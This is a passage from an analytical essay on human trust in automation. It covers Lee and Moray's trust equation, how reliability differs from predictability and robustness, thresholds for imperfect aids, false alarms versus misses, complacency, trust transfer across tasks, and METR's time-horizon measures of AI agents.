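If performance stays steady and a fault of code 4 occurs on every trial, the equation predicts that trust falls 2.96 points below its starting level, then 3.46, then 3.75, and levels off 4.13 points down. According to Jieun Lee, however, the trust of Lee and Moray's operators was lowest when the fault first appeared and could then recover while the fault continued, though not to its previous level. In the equation, trust can recover this way only if performance improves during the fault. That may have happened, because Raeth and Reising explain that performance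 (P) here means the combined performance of the operator and the automation. An operator who learns to work around a bad pump raises P by his own skill, and the equation then predicts more trust in the system, so it is hard to treat P as a measure of the machine's competence.

Lee and Moray looked back only one trial because, as Moray explained to Raeth and Reising, the software added earlier trials one at a time, and the second and third trials back did not improve the fit. Operators had not necessarily forgotten the older trials, since their previous level of trust already contained a trace of all the trials before it.

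If the plant ran faultlessly at 88 per cent or more, the equation would eventually predict trust above 10, the top of the scale, so it is best read as a description of movements around an ordinary level. It also assumes that a ten-point rise in performance adds as much trust as a ten-point fall removes. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* cites Lee and Moray's own work, among others, for the finding that failures move trust much more than successes do. The fault term captures some of this difference. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) deals with it more directly by switching between several linear equations, so that trust can respond to good and bad performance at different rates.

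Raeth and Reising ran into another limit when they extended the equation to pilots. To cover complete failure, they added a code of 5 for a fault of 100 per cent. John Lee advised them that 45 per cent was a more likely extrapolation from his data. They kept their figure but conceded that no experimental data supported the extension. They also added a measure of danger and a longer memory. The results are predictions about simulated pilots and provide no new evidence about how real pilots trust.

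### Trust and self-confidence

Muir and Moray found a high correlation between trust and use, with operators using automation they trusted and doing the job by hand when they distrusted it. Operators also monitored the automation less when they trusted it more. This saves effort, but the operators with the most trust therefore collect the least evidence that might correct it.

The decision to switch to manual control depends on something else as well, which is how good the operator thinks he is at doing the job himself. John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, his doctoral dissertation, examined the two attitudes together in four experiments on a simulated pasteurisation plant. He and Moray published further work on self-confidence in 1994. A simple way to write the idea is

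tendency to use the automation = bias + k × (trust − self-confidence)

where k is a positive number, and the bias is a person's standing preference for or against automatic control. Suppose that two operators have no bias either way. One rates her trust in the automatic pump at 6 and her own skill at 8, so she runs it by hand. The other trusts the pump less, at 4, but rates his own skill at 2, and he leaves it on automatic. Anyone who judged their trust by their behaviour would get the two of them the wrong way round.

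In John Lee's second experiment, a time-series model that combined trust, self-confidence and individual biases explained 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variation in how much operators used the three automatic controllers. The third experiment gave similar results with different faults. These figures are high for research on human behaviour, but they do not measure how much trust alone explains. Such a model also predicts later behaviour from earlier behaviour, so it will look accurate if operators merely stick to their habits.

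Jieun Lee's replication gives some idea of how strong such habits can be. Of the nine operators whose data she kept, three never used the automatic pump and three never used the manual one. The correlation between trust and time on automatic was 0.31, so trust accounted for about a tenth of the variation in use. Her experiment and John Lee's differed too much for an exact comparison, but the gap between their results suggests that much of his model's explanatory power came from self-confidence, bias and habit.

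The finding about self-confidence fits the competence view. An operator who weighs her trust in the pump against her confidence in herself is comparing two estimates of competence, and it is sensible to choose the higher one. The biases are harder for that view to explain. In John Lee's third experiment, they corresponded to the operators' general attitudes towards automation, which people presumably already held before the experiment. Lee and See also cite Lee and Moray's 1994 paper as evidence that some people's trust changes substantially when a machine's capability changes, while other people's trust changes relatively little. The machine's record, good or bad, would have less effect on the second group's trust.

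The strong form of the competence thesis allows for such differences between people, but the equation for trust is less reliable as a description of any one person, because it may fit the average of a group whose members respond quite differently.

### Equipment problems

The main strength of these studies is their experimental design. Muir, Moray and John Lee changed the pump and trust changed afterwards, so they did not have to rely on correlations between people's opinions of a machine and their use of it. The samples were small and Lee and Moray's operators were inexperienced, but it would be unreasonable to doubt that a large fault lowers trust in a pump. Small samples are a bigger problem for the finer claims, such as the order in which the bases of trust develop or the exact size of a coefficient.

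The size of the effect also depends on the size of the fault. Average trust ranged only from 73 to 85 out of 100 across Jieun Lee's nine conditions. Muir and Moray had found that errors in the pump's control and its display both affected trust, but in her study only the display made a significant difference overall. Trust averaged 83 when the display was accurate and 75 when it fluctuated.

She called the accurate display "honest", and a display that misreports the pump's flow is the closest this line of research comes to studying dishonesty. A display that consistently read 10 per cent too high did not significantly reduce trust, although it misled the operator just as surely as one that fluctuated, so the results do not show that operators cared more about honesty than about skill. More importantly, she had told the operators that the plant's settings might vary because of equipment problems,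 which gave them an innocent explanation for every error before they saw it.

Lee and Moray's instructions also directed participants' attention to performance. In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024) quote them as telling participants that they would "assess the plant's performance based on four criteria", which were predictability, dependability, faith and trust itself. Dekarske and colleagues suggest that this may have led people to tie their trust to performance. Their suggestion is reasonable, because an operator who follows the instruction will report trust as a kind of performance rating, and performance will then predict trust in a regression.

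In their own experiment, Dekarske and colleagues varied both the capability of an automated searcher and the way it moved. The searcher helped 80 people count hidden targets on a screen, and reported 20, 50 or 100 per cent of the targets it had found. It moved up and down in neat rows, at random, or straight from one target to the next. Their earlier analysis had found that trust rose with capability, but also that people gave higher ratings to searchers whose movements were easier to read. The comparison is imperfect, because a searcher that moves at random will also miss targets. Still, a searcher that went straight to every target looked much like one that moved at random, and a high success rate did not make its method any clearer.

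The pasteurisation experiments varied the pump's errors, but not the reason for them or whose interests the pump served. Real dairies gave the experimenters little reason to do so, but it would not have been difficult. Two groups of operators could use the same pump, with the same constant error of 10 per cent. The experimenter would tell one group that a valve had worn out, and the other that the manufacturer charged by the litre pumped and had set the pump to run high. Both groups would also be told that the error would never change, to keep their forecasts equal. If the two groups then gave the same ratings of trust, the strong thesis would have passed a serious test.

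## Reliability and predictability are different properties

A machine can be reliable or predictable without being both. A gauge that always reads 10 degrees too high is never right, but its error is predictable, so an operator who knows about it can subtract 10 to get the correct temperature. A fault detector that is right 95 per cent of the time and errs at random is reliable, but nobody can predict which of its next hundred reports will be wrong.

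To define the two properties exactly, let x stand for everything the user can see before a task begins, such as the weather or the load on the plant. Let p(x) be the probability that the system will get the task right in those circumstances. Reliability is the rate at which the system gets a given kind of task right under stated conditions, which is the average of p(x) over all the tasks:

r = E[p(x)]

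The predictability of failures depends on how much p(x) varies around that average. One way to express it is as a proportion:

S = Var[p(x)] / (r × (1 − r))

S is 1 if the user can tell from the visible signs exactly which tasks the system will fail, and 0 if the signs are no help in predicting this. S is undefined for a system that is always right or always wrong, but the user can then predict the result from the system's record alone.

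The two properties are not completely independent. If a system is right 99.9 per cent of the time, someone who always predicts success will be wrong only once in a thousand tasks, even if S is 0. But that person cannot foresee the one failure, which matters a great deal if that failure runs the ship aground.

### Two aids that are each right 90 times in 100

In this illustrative example, with invented numbers, a user has to say whether each of 100 aerial photographs shows a vehicle. On her own she is right 80 per cent of the time. She can have one of two aids, each of which is right on 90 photographs. The fog aid fails only on the ten foggy photographs. The random aid also fails on ten, but nothing about a photograph indicates whether the aid will fail on it.

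The user should follow the fog aid on the 90 clear photographs and judge the ten foggy ones herself. Her expected total is 90 + (10 × 0.8) = 98 correct answers. She should follow the random aid every time, because it has a 90 per cent chance of being right on any photograph and she has only an 80 per cent chance. Her expected total is then 90.

Judging every photograph herself and then comparing answers with the random aid would not help her. If their errors are independent, she can expect 18 disagreements in which the aid is right and eight in which she is, so she should still accept the aid's answer when they disagree. She could get more than 90 right only if she had some idea of how certain her own answers were, or if the aid gave a confidence rating with each of its answers.

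More generally, if u is the user's own accuracy, the best expected score is the average of whichever is larger on each task, p(x) or u. This makes predictability worth a surprising amount of reliability:

| Aid | Right on its own | Best policy | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random aid | 90 | Always follow it | 90 |
| Fog aid, 10 foggy photographs | 90 | Take over in fog | 98 |
| Fog aid, 30 foggy photographs | 70 | Take over in fog | 94 |
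| Fog aid, 50 foggy photographs | 50 | Take over in fog | 90 |

A fog aid that is right half the time is therefore as useful to this user as one that errs at random and is right nine times in ten. This generously assumes that she knows fog is the problem and that she is as accurate in fog as elsewhere. If she could only guess at foggy photographs, the total of 98 would fall to 95.

Real users also fall short of the best policy, so the totals in the table are best read as upper limits. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes an experiment in which an aid gave people a yes-or-no judgement and an estimate of its certainty. The aid had a sensitivity (d′) of 3, so it would be right about 93 per cent of the time if it were unbiased and both answers were equally common. People who used it performed almost as badly as the least efficient strategies the researchers modelled, and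 they used its help less efficiently than people working in pairs used each other's.

### The 70 per cent threshold

An aid that errs at random can help the user in the example only if it is more accurate than she is. Human-factors researchers have looked for a more general accuracy threshold below which using an aid is worse than having none. In 2007 Wickens and Dixon put it at about 70 per cent.

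*Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), describes how Wickens and Dixon estimated how reliable an aid must be to improve performance. Wickens and Dixon found 16 studies in which people did a task both with an imperfect aid and without one, which gave them 35 comparisons. They scored a comparison 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it, and 0 otherwise, with a few scores of 2 or −2 for studies that tested several levels of reliability. The straight line they fitted to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 63 to 77.

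Rein and colleagues objected to the scoring. Statistical significance depends on the number of people in a study, so a trivial benefit in a large experiment would score 1 and a large benefit in a small experiment might score 0. They repeated the analysis with effect sizes (d), which divide the difference in performance by its standard deviation. They dropped some studies that lacked a proper comparison and added three others, which left 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Their line was

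d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

which crosses zero at 65 per cent. That looks like good agreement, but the confidence interval for the crossing point ran from 39 to 72 per cent. On a yes-or-no question with equally common answers, an aid that is right 39 per cent of the time does worse than a coin.

The threshold also depends on two of the 12 studies, the only ones that found an aid made performance worse. Without them, the line would not cross zero. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, in which the aid helped with a secondary task. Elsewhere in the data, aids that were right 67 per cent of the time greatly improved performance in a visual search task, while people operating simulated drones did slightly worse with an aid that was right 80 per cent of the time, though the difference was not statistically significant.

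An aid can be worse than none because people often don't ignore it, even though they can. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), which puts the threshold nearer 75 per cent, notes that people may keep depending on an aid below that level even when they would do better without it. If so, the threshold depends partly on how people use aids, and there is no reason to expect it to be the same for a pilot with three other tasks and a student with one.

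Any threshold is also difficult to apply because a system's reliability depends on what one counts as an opportunity to be wrong. Rein and colleagues wanted to apply their figure to Conflict Probe, software that warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes before two aircraft are likely to come too close. Most pairs of aircraft are in no danger, and the software correctly gives no warning about them. Conflict Probe scored above the whole confidence interval for the threshold when the researchers counted a large set of these cases as successes, and below it when they counted none. A reliability percentage therefore means very little without the "stated conditions" that the definition of reliability requires.

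### False alarms and misses

Percentage correct also doesn't show which kind of error a system makes. If only one event in 20 is a real fault, an alarm that never sounds is right 95 per cent of the time. In one experiment that Rein and colleagues include, an aid was 95 per cent reliable but caught only 40 per cent of the signals.

Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which they use more narrowly than usual to mean doing nothing while the alarm is silent. Joachim Meyer (2001) argued that false alarms and misses affect people's responses differently. It would be logical for false alarms to reduce compliance and for misses to reduce reliance. A boiler operator whose alarm often sounds when nothing is wrong should check the gauges before shutting down the boiler, but has no reason to worry when the alarm is quiet.

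Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) compared the two kinds of error in a flight task, in one of the two experiments that found harm. Both aids in the table below were right 60 per cent of the time. The counts per 100 events are calculated from the rates that Rein and colleagues list, which imply that half the events were real signals. The effects compare performance with each aid to performance with no aid.

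| | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 90, of which 50 genuine | 10, all genuine |
| Silences | 10, all correct | 90, of which 50 correct |
| Effect sizes (d) | −2.23 and −2.37 | −1.01 and 0.37 |

The two aids are equally reliable, and their failures are equally predictable, because each gives one kind of message that is always right and another that is right five times in nine. But the aid with false alarms did much more damage. A likely reason is that it interrupted the participants nine times as often, a difference that neither reliability nor predictability measures. One of the four effects (0.37) is an estimate from incomplete data, but the other result for the aid that missed events was also less than half as bad as either result for the aid with false alarms.

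Other evidence is less clear. In the second study that found harm, by Dixon and Wickens (2006), aids that were right 64 per cent of the time had effects of −0.78 and −0.42 when prone to false alarms, and −0.43 and −0.68 when prone to misses. Across all their studies, Rein and colleagues found no statistically reliable link between an aid's false-alarm rate and its benefit. A weak tendency for false alarms to do harm reversed when they removed four extreme results.

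Percentage point for percentage point, misses can even affect people's behaviour more than false alarms do. Gérard and Manzey (2010) lowered the share of alarms that were genuine from 90 to 70 per cent, and people's unchecked compliance fell by about a quarter. Lowering the share of correct silences from 98 to 93 per cent reduced unchecked reliance by the same amount. Being stricter about silence is sensible because a missed fault is often worse than an unnecessary check.

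Most of these studies measured behaviour. *Type of automation failure* (2004), a thesis on decision aids, also measured trust and found that false alarms reduced it significantly more than misses did, and that people often thought an aid was less reliable than it was. Both results would make sense if people notice and remember false alarms more easily, since a miss triggers no alarm. The results are consistent with the weak competence thesis, because false alarms and misses are both failures of performance, but they mean that a single number for reliability will not predict trust very well.

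### Steady automation and missed failures

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how people respond when a system's reliability stays constant. Forty people used a flight simulation in which they did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored for system malfunctions. For some participants, the automation detected a constant proportion of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the proportion switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions it missed.

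Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had already described what seems to be the first of the paper's two experiments. Its 24 participants watched four gauges, with 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute block. The automation caught 14 of them (87.5 per cent) at its more reliable setting and nine (56.25 per cent) at its less reliable one. The researchers had warned participants that the automation was not completely reliable and that they would have to catch the malfunctions it missed.

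People whose automation alternated in reliability soon became good at catching the malfunctions it missed, and after the fourth block they caught more than 80 per cent of them. People whose automation had constant reliability continued to catch few. Average reliability cannot explain the difference, because the alternating automation caught about 72 per cent of malfunctions overall, which is also the average of the two constant levels.

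More surprisingly, people with constant automation that missed seven of 16 malfunctions in every block did not watch it significantly better than people whose constant automation missed only two. With so few participants in each subgroup, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected. Even so, while it would be reasonable to watch the better automation less closely, the low detection rate with the worse automation is hard to describe as well-calibrated trust.

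The researchers drew their explanation from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed view of something when they first encounter it and keep that view as long as it behaves the same way. If automation visibly changed, people would keep reassessing it. When the automation stopped working altogether for 20 minutes at the end of the experiment, people who had used constant automation caught more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than the other group.

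The effect depended on people having other tasks. When watching the system was their only job, they detected its failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability varied. Constant automation therefore seems to affect where people direct their attention when several tasks compete for it. Parasuraman and colleagues found in the 1992 experiment that the people using constant automation did no better at tracking or fuel management than those who watched the automation more closely, which is evidence against the idea that they were sensibly spending their effort elsewhere.

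More reliable automation can even lower the share of malfunctions caught. If automation catches a proportion r of malfunctions (its reliability) and its supervisor catches a proportion m of the rest, together they catch r + (1 − r)m. Suppose, for illustration, that the automation catches 72 per cent and an alert supervisor catches 80 per cent of the rest. Together they catch 94 per cent. If the automation instead catches 87.5 per cent, but this lulls the supervisor into catching only 30 per cent of the rest, the total falls to 91 per cent. In the 1992 experiment, people and automation together performed better when the automation's reliability varied, especially after the automation shut down. The researchers suspected that complacency could do similar harm even when automation was at least 99 per cent reliable.

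A steady record gives people a good reason to trust a system, but it can also lead them to stop watching it. Trust can then be high while safety is low, as on the *Royal Majesty*. The 1992 report measured failure detection, not trust, so the link to trust is partly an inference, although Muir and Moray's operators did monitor automation less when they trusted it more.

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a study from about the same time in which Knee and Schryver also blamed misplaced trust partly on consistent, reliable performance in tasks that operators may not fully understand. They thought such performance could lead to "blind reliance", in which an operator accepts a machine's actions "without question of its intent or motives".

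Muir defined predictability as the perceived consistency of a machine's actions, and by that definition the constant automation was the more predictable. But individual malfunctions came at unpredictable times in every condition, so the result doesn't show that predictability is dangerous. Participants with constant automation could learn its failure rate, which told them roughly how many failures to expect but not when to look for them. The fog aid is predictable in the more useful sense, because fog is a signal to pay attention. A designer who wants alert operators would do better to show them the conditions in which the system fails than to vary its reliability.

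### Does predictability belong to the machine?

Some evidence suggests that predictability affects trust as well as performance. Lewis and colleagues cite research in which faults that people knew about in advance did not necessarily reduce their trust, perhaps because the knowledge reduced their uncertainty. They suggest that predictability may be at least as important as reliability. Muir and Moray's finding that variable pump errors reduced trust more than large constant ones is consistent with this, although Jieun Lee did not reproduce an advantage for constant errors.

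Telling people how reliable a system is also has some effect. Mehrotra and colleagues report that people who did not know the reliability of a combat identification aid trusted and relied on it less than people who did. Bauhs and Cooke (1994) found that information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice. But someone who learns that an aid is right 90 per cent of the time still does not know when it will be wrong.

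Suppose the user of the fog aid has never noticed that its failures coincide with fog. To her, the aid is right nine times in ten and fails for no apparent reason. Her best policy is to follow it every time, and she scores 90, as she would with the random aid. When a colleague tells her about the fog, the aid becomes predictable to her and her expected score rises to 98, although the aid has not changed.

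Predictability therefore depends on whether the machine's failures follow a pattern, whether the user can see the signs of that pattern in time, and whether she has learned what those signs mean. The first depends on the machine and its surroundings, the second often depends on the display, and the third depends on the user.

A system's reliability has a correct value even when people misjudge how often the system is right. An engineer can calculate it from a log of the system's results without knowing anything about who used it. If the log also recorded the weather, the engineer could see that the fog aid's failures follow a pattern, but not whether the user could foresee them.

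This distinction affects how to interpret the predictability ratings in the pasteurisation experiments. If an operator's ratings of predictability and overall trust rise together over several weeks, the pump may have become steadier, the operator may have learned how it behaves, or she may have come to like it and rated it higher on everything. Only the first is a change in the machine, so the correlation does not establish that a property of the machine determines trust.

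Researchers would get a better measure by asking users, before each task, how likely the system is to get it right, and then scoring their forecasts. The Brier score, a standard method, averages the squared differences between the forecasts and the results (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), so lower is better. A user who knows about the fog will forecast 1 for clear photographs and 0 for foggy ones, and will score 0. Without that knowledge, the best strategy is to forecast 0.9 every time, which gives a score of (0.9 × 0.01) + (0.1 × 0.81) = 0.09. That is also the best score anyone can expect with the random aid. If researchers also collected trust ratings, they could see whether trust rises when people learn to foresee the machine's failures, even though it fails just as often.

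If predictability affects trust separately from reliability, the strong competence thesis is false when "perceived performance" means perceived success rate. Two users could agree that the fog aid is right 90 per cent of the time and still trust it to different degrees, because only one of them knows when it fails. They differ in their knowledge of how the aid works, which Lee and See would call process information.

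A defender of competence-based models can reply, as with the respected maker's name, that knowing about the fog raises trust only by changing the performance the user expects. This is plausible and fits the evidence about known faults. But perceived performance then has to mean the performance the user expects in each kind of case, and two people who have watched the same machine produce the same results may differ widely in what they expect.

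## Capability and robustness: doing more, and holding up when conditions change

A user's expectations of a machine also cover jobs she has never seen it do. A boiler operator who has watched a controller hold a steady pressure for a year may have to decide whether to let it run a cold start, or whether to leave it on when wet fuel is delivered. She can't decide either from its reliability on steady loads with dry fuel. The first decision depends on the controller's capability, which is the range and difficulty of the tasks it can do, and the second on its robustness, which is how well its performance holds up when the task or the conditions vary.

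Reliability, capability and robustness can all be defined using p(k, c), the rate at which a system gets task k right under conditions c. Reliability is p for one kind of task under one set of conditions. Capability depends on how many kinds of task the system can do with p above some minimum in good conditions, and how difficult those tasks are. Robustness is the share of p that remains when conditions change from c to c′, or p(k, c′) / p(k, c). The table gives invented success rates, in per cent, for two controllers.

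| | Steady load, dry fuel | Steady load, wet fuel | Cold start, dry fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 99 | 95 | 0 |
| Controller B | 90 | 54 | 70 |

Controller A is more reliable than controller B at its usual job. It is also more robust, because it keeps 96 per cent of its success rate when the fuel is wet, while B keeps 60 per cent. B is more capable, since A cannot do a cold start, but B counts as able to do one only if the plant's minimum success rate is low enough, such as 50 per cent rather than 80.

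### Two meanings of robustness

Sheridan uses robustness to mean coping with variations of the task, which is close to capability. In machine learning, robustness usually means that a system's output stays stable when its input changes in ways that should not matter. A controller that is robust in this sense will do exactly what it did before if a new sensor reports the temperature in Fahrenheit. To be robust in Sheridan's sense, it must change what it does when the fuel is wetter, for example by supplying more air. A controller that ignored its sensors would have perfectly stable output but none of the flexibility Sheridan had in mind.

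Engineers can test for either kind if they know what conditions to expect. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) reports that NASA does part of its testing of a spacecraft design at the extremes of the environment the craft will face. Most users never see tests like these, so they have to generalise from the tasks they have watched the system do.

### How trust spreads to new tasks

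Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) studied how people's trust in a machine carries over from one task to another in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*. They showed 32 people a real robot that picked up objects and moved around a laboratory furnished like a small flat, and a simulated self-driving car that parked and negotiated junctions. For each machine, participants sorted 12 tasks into four groups by category and difficulty, then watched it either succeed or fail at two tasks from one group. Before and after this demonstration, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the machine to do three tasks they did not watch.

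Trust carried over mainly between tasks of the same category. People's trust in the household robot to do the task they had watched differed by 0.28 points on average from their trust in it to do other tasks of the same category, and by 1.78 points from their trust in it to do tasks of the other category. Watching the robot also changed trust across categories, but by less. One participant trusted the robot to lift a can of chips because the can was shaped like the bottle she had seen it lift.

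Trust also carried over more from hard tasks to easier ones than from easy tasks to harder ones. After people watched the car succeed at a difficult task, their trust in it for that task and for an easier one differed by 1.25 points. After they watched it succeed at an easy task, the difference between that task and a harder one was 2.43 points. The household robot produced the same pattern. Distrust seemed to spread the other way, from easy tasks to hard ones, though that result was not statistically significant. One participant whose robot had failed to get round a stationary object doubted that it could follow a moving one.

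These results count against measuring trust in a versatile machine with one number. Soh and colleagues also gave participants Muir's questionnaire about general trust. Its scores correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in tasks of the same category and difficulty as the ones participants had watched, but at only 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in tasks from the other category. General trust therefore accounted for about 87 per cent of the variation in the first case and between 25 and 36 per cent in the second.

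The researchers proposed that trust is a function over tasks, written τₜ(x), which gives a value between 0 and 1 for a task with features x at time t. Each time a person watches the robot, the whole function changes:

τₜ = g(τₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

where o is the task the person saw and whether the robot succeeded. In one version of the model, the effect on another task depends on how similar the two tasks are:

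k(x, x′) = exp(−d²)

where d is the distance between them in a "psychological task space". The model learns this space from people's trust ratings and from word-based descriptions of the tasks. Suppose that lifting a bottle and lifting a can are 0.3 apart, and that lifting a bottle and crossing a room are 1.5 apart (both distances are invented). If one success with a bottle adds 1 point to the underlying score for bottles, it adds 0.91 for cans and 0.11 for crossing the room. A final step converts the scores to values between 0 and 1.

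Similarity between two tasks is the same in both directions, but people's trust transfers more easily from hard tasks to easy ones. To allow for this, the researchers gave the model lower starting estimates for tasks people thought difficult, so raising them took more evidence. Their models predicted trust in new tasks, and the trust of new users, better than earlier models that gave each robot a single level of trust. Lee and Moray's equation for the pasteurisation plant is of that earlier type.

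This improves the competence view but stays within it. Soh and colleagues assumed that robots do not deliberately deceive people, and asked only about trust in what the robots could do. A later paper from largely the same group, *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019), found that people's beliefs about a robot's intentions seem to transfer to new tasks separately from their beliefs about its capability. Soh and colleagues' 2018 experiment also tested trust under mild conditions, since each person watched only two tasks per machine, the researchers avoided catastrophic failures, and nobody had anything to lose.

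### Errors on easy tasks

If people assume that a machine that can do hard tasks can also do easy ones, its failure on an easy task should reduce their trust in it. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) tested this with a target-detection aid. For some participants the aid missed targets that a person could easily spot, and for others it missed only difficult ones. The first group trusted the aid less, disagreed with it more often on difficult trials, where they most needed help, and performed worse overall. In a second experiment, false alarms on easy trials had similar effects.

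Hobbs and colleagues describe a tendency to assume that automation is perfect, so that trust falls quickly after any error. That could explain why people lose trust after an error, but not why they lose more trust when the error is on an easy task than on a hard one.

A mistake on an easy task can be stronger evidence that an aid is poor than a mistake on a hard one, because good aids almost never make easy mistakes. Suppose a user thinks her aid is equally likely to be good or poor. She believes that a good aid gets 99 per cent of easy photographs and 70 per cent of hard ones right, and that a poor aid gets 80 and 50 per cent right. If the aid fails on a hard photograph, the probability that it is good drops from 50 per cent to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.50), or 37.5 per cent. If it fails on an easy one instead, the probability drops to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20), or about 5 per cent.

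The user's reasoning is sound as long as the photographs she finds easy are also easy for the aid. Suppose instead that her sense of difficulty is unrelated to what is difficult for the aid, and that the same two aids spread their errors evenly over a set that is half easy and half hard. The good aid is then right 84.5 per cent of the time on both kinds of photograph, and the poor one 65 per cent. Any failure should lower the probability that the aid is good to about 31 per cent. She would badly overreact if she lowered it to 5 per cent after a mistake on an easy photograph.

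### Difficulty for people and for AI

Some of the best evidence on whether people and AI systems find the same tasks difficult comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It measures each task's difficulty by how long skilled people need to do it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 of these tasks. Among tasks that took people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the systems. Outside that range, difficulty for AI rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time.

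Tasks that take people about the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an agent running GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

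Success also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how the company uses its own coding agents, gives a success rate of 79 per cent for monitoring the training of a model, 35 per cent for launching it, and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

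So a user who sees an agent fail at a five-minute job has less reason than she would think to doubt it on a 25-minute one, and its success at a difficult job is weaker evidence than usual that it will succeed at an easy one. The inference still works in some cases, since a five-hour task is much harder for these systems than a half-hour one, as most people would guess. A defender of the competence view can say that users will learn the new pattern, just as they could learn about the fog, but fog is visible, and it isn't clear how users could see in advance which third of the two-hour tasks the agent will fail.

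### Time horizons

METR summarises each model's results as a time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Task length is measured by how long the work takes a person. The model should succeed half the time on tasks as long as its 50 per cent horizon, and four times in five on tasks as long as its 80 per cent horizon. Neither horizon measures how long a model can work alone, and when agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

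To find a model's horizon, METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where P is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon therefore combines capability and reliability, because one has to choose a success rate before asking how much the model can do.

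METR added Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, with a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50 per cent and about 3 hours at 80 per cent. If those figures were exact, b would be about 0.83, and the same curve would put the 99 per cent horizon at under four minutes. That last figure only illustrates the size of the gap, because Fithian found that human time hardly predicts difficulty for tasks that short. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

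The top of the range is uncertain for a different reason. METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to estimate where it succeeds half the time, and the best models now solve some of the hardest tasks METR has. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so "at least 16 hours" is best read as a lower bound. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America.

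Reliability is still improving, despite the large gap between the two horizons. The trends at 50 and 80 per cent are very similar, and METR expects the same at higher success rates. On the curve for Mythos Preview, doubling both horizons would raise the model's success rate on three-hour tasks from 80 to about 88 per cent. On a fixed set of tasks, then, reliability rises with capability, as a defender of competence-based trust would hope. But people don't keep giving a more capable system the same tasks. If they give it the longest tasks it can complete half the time, it will keep failing half the time however capable it becomes.

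Horizons also depend on the test conditions. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a computer can check. Its researchers found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result rather than using automatic scoring. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed an estimated 46 per cent of two- to four-hour research tasks and 35 per cent of four- to eight-hour ones. On that work, a 50 per cent horizon would be a few hours at most.

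Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such figures that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied. The comparison is rough, because the models, tasks and criteria for success all differ, and researchers choose which jobs to give their agents. OpenAI's agents were also improving quickly, having completed 23 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March, half the October rate. But the gap is too large to ignore, and it is what one would expect if the models are less robust to messy conditions than their benchmark scores suggest.

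### Measuring the reliability of agents

A success rate also doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes 12 measures of what success rates leave out. It groups them under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, four concerns that recur in the safety standards of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The paper therefore uses "reliability" to mean much more than the rate of success under stated conditions.

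They explain why they did not use the classical engineering definition of reliability, the probability that a system will work without failure for a given period under given conditions. An agent that browses the web and takes instructions in ordinary language has no fixed set of conditions. What counts as a failure is also often unclear, for instance when an agent reaches the right result by an unsafe route.

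Consistency is how far an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. The measure for outcomes is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

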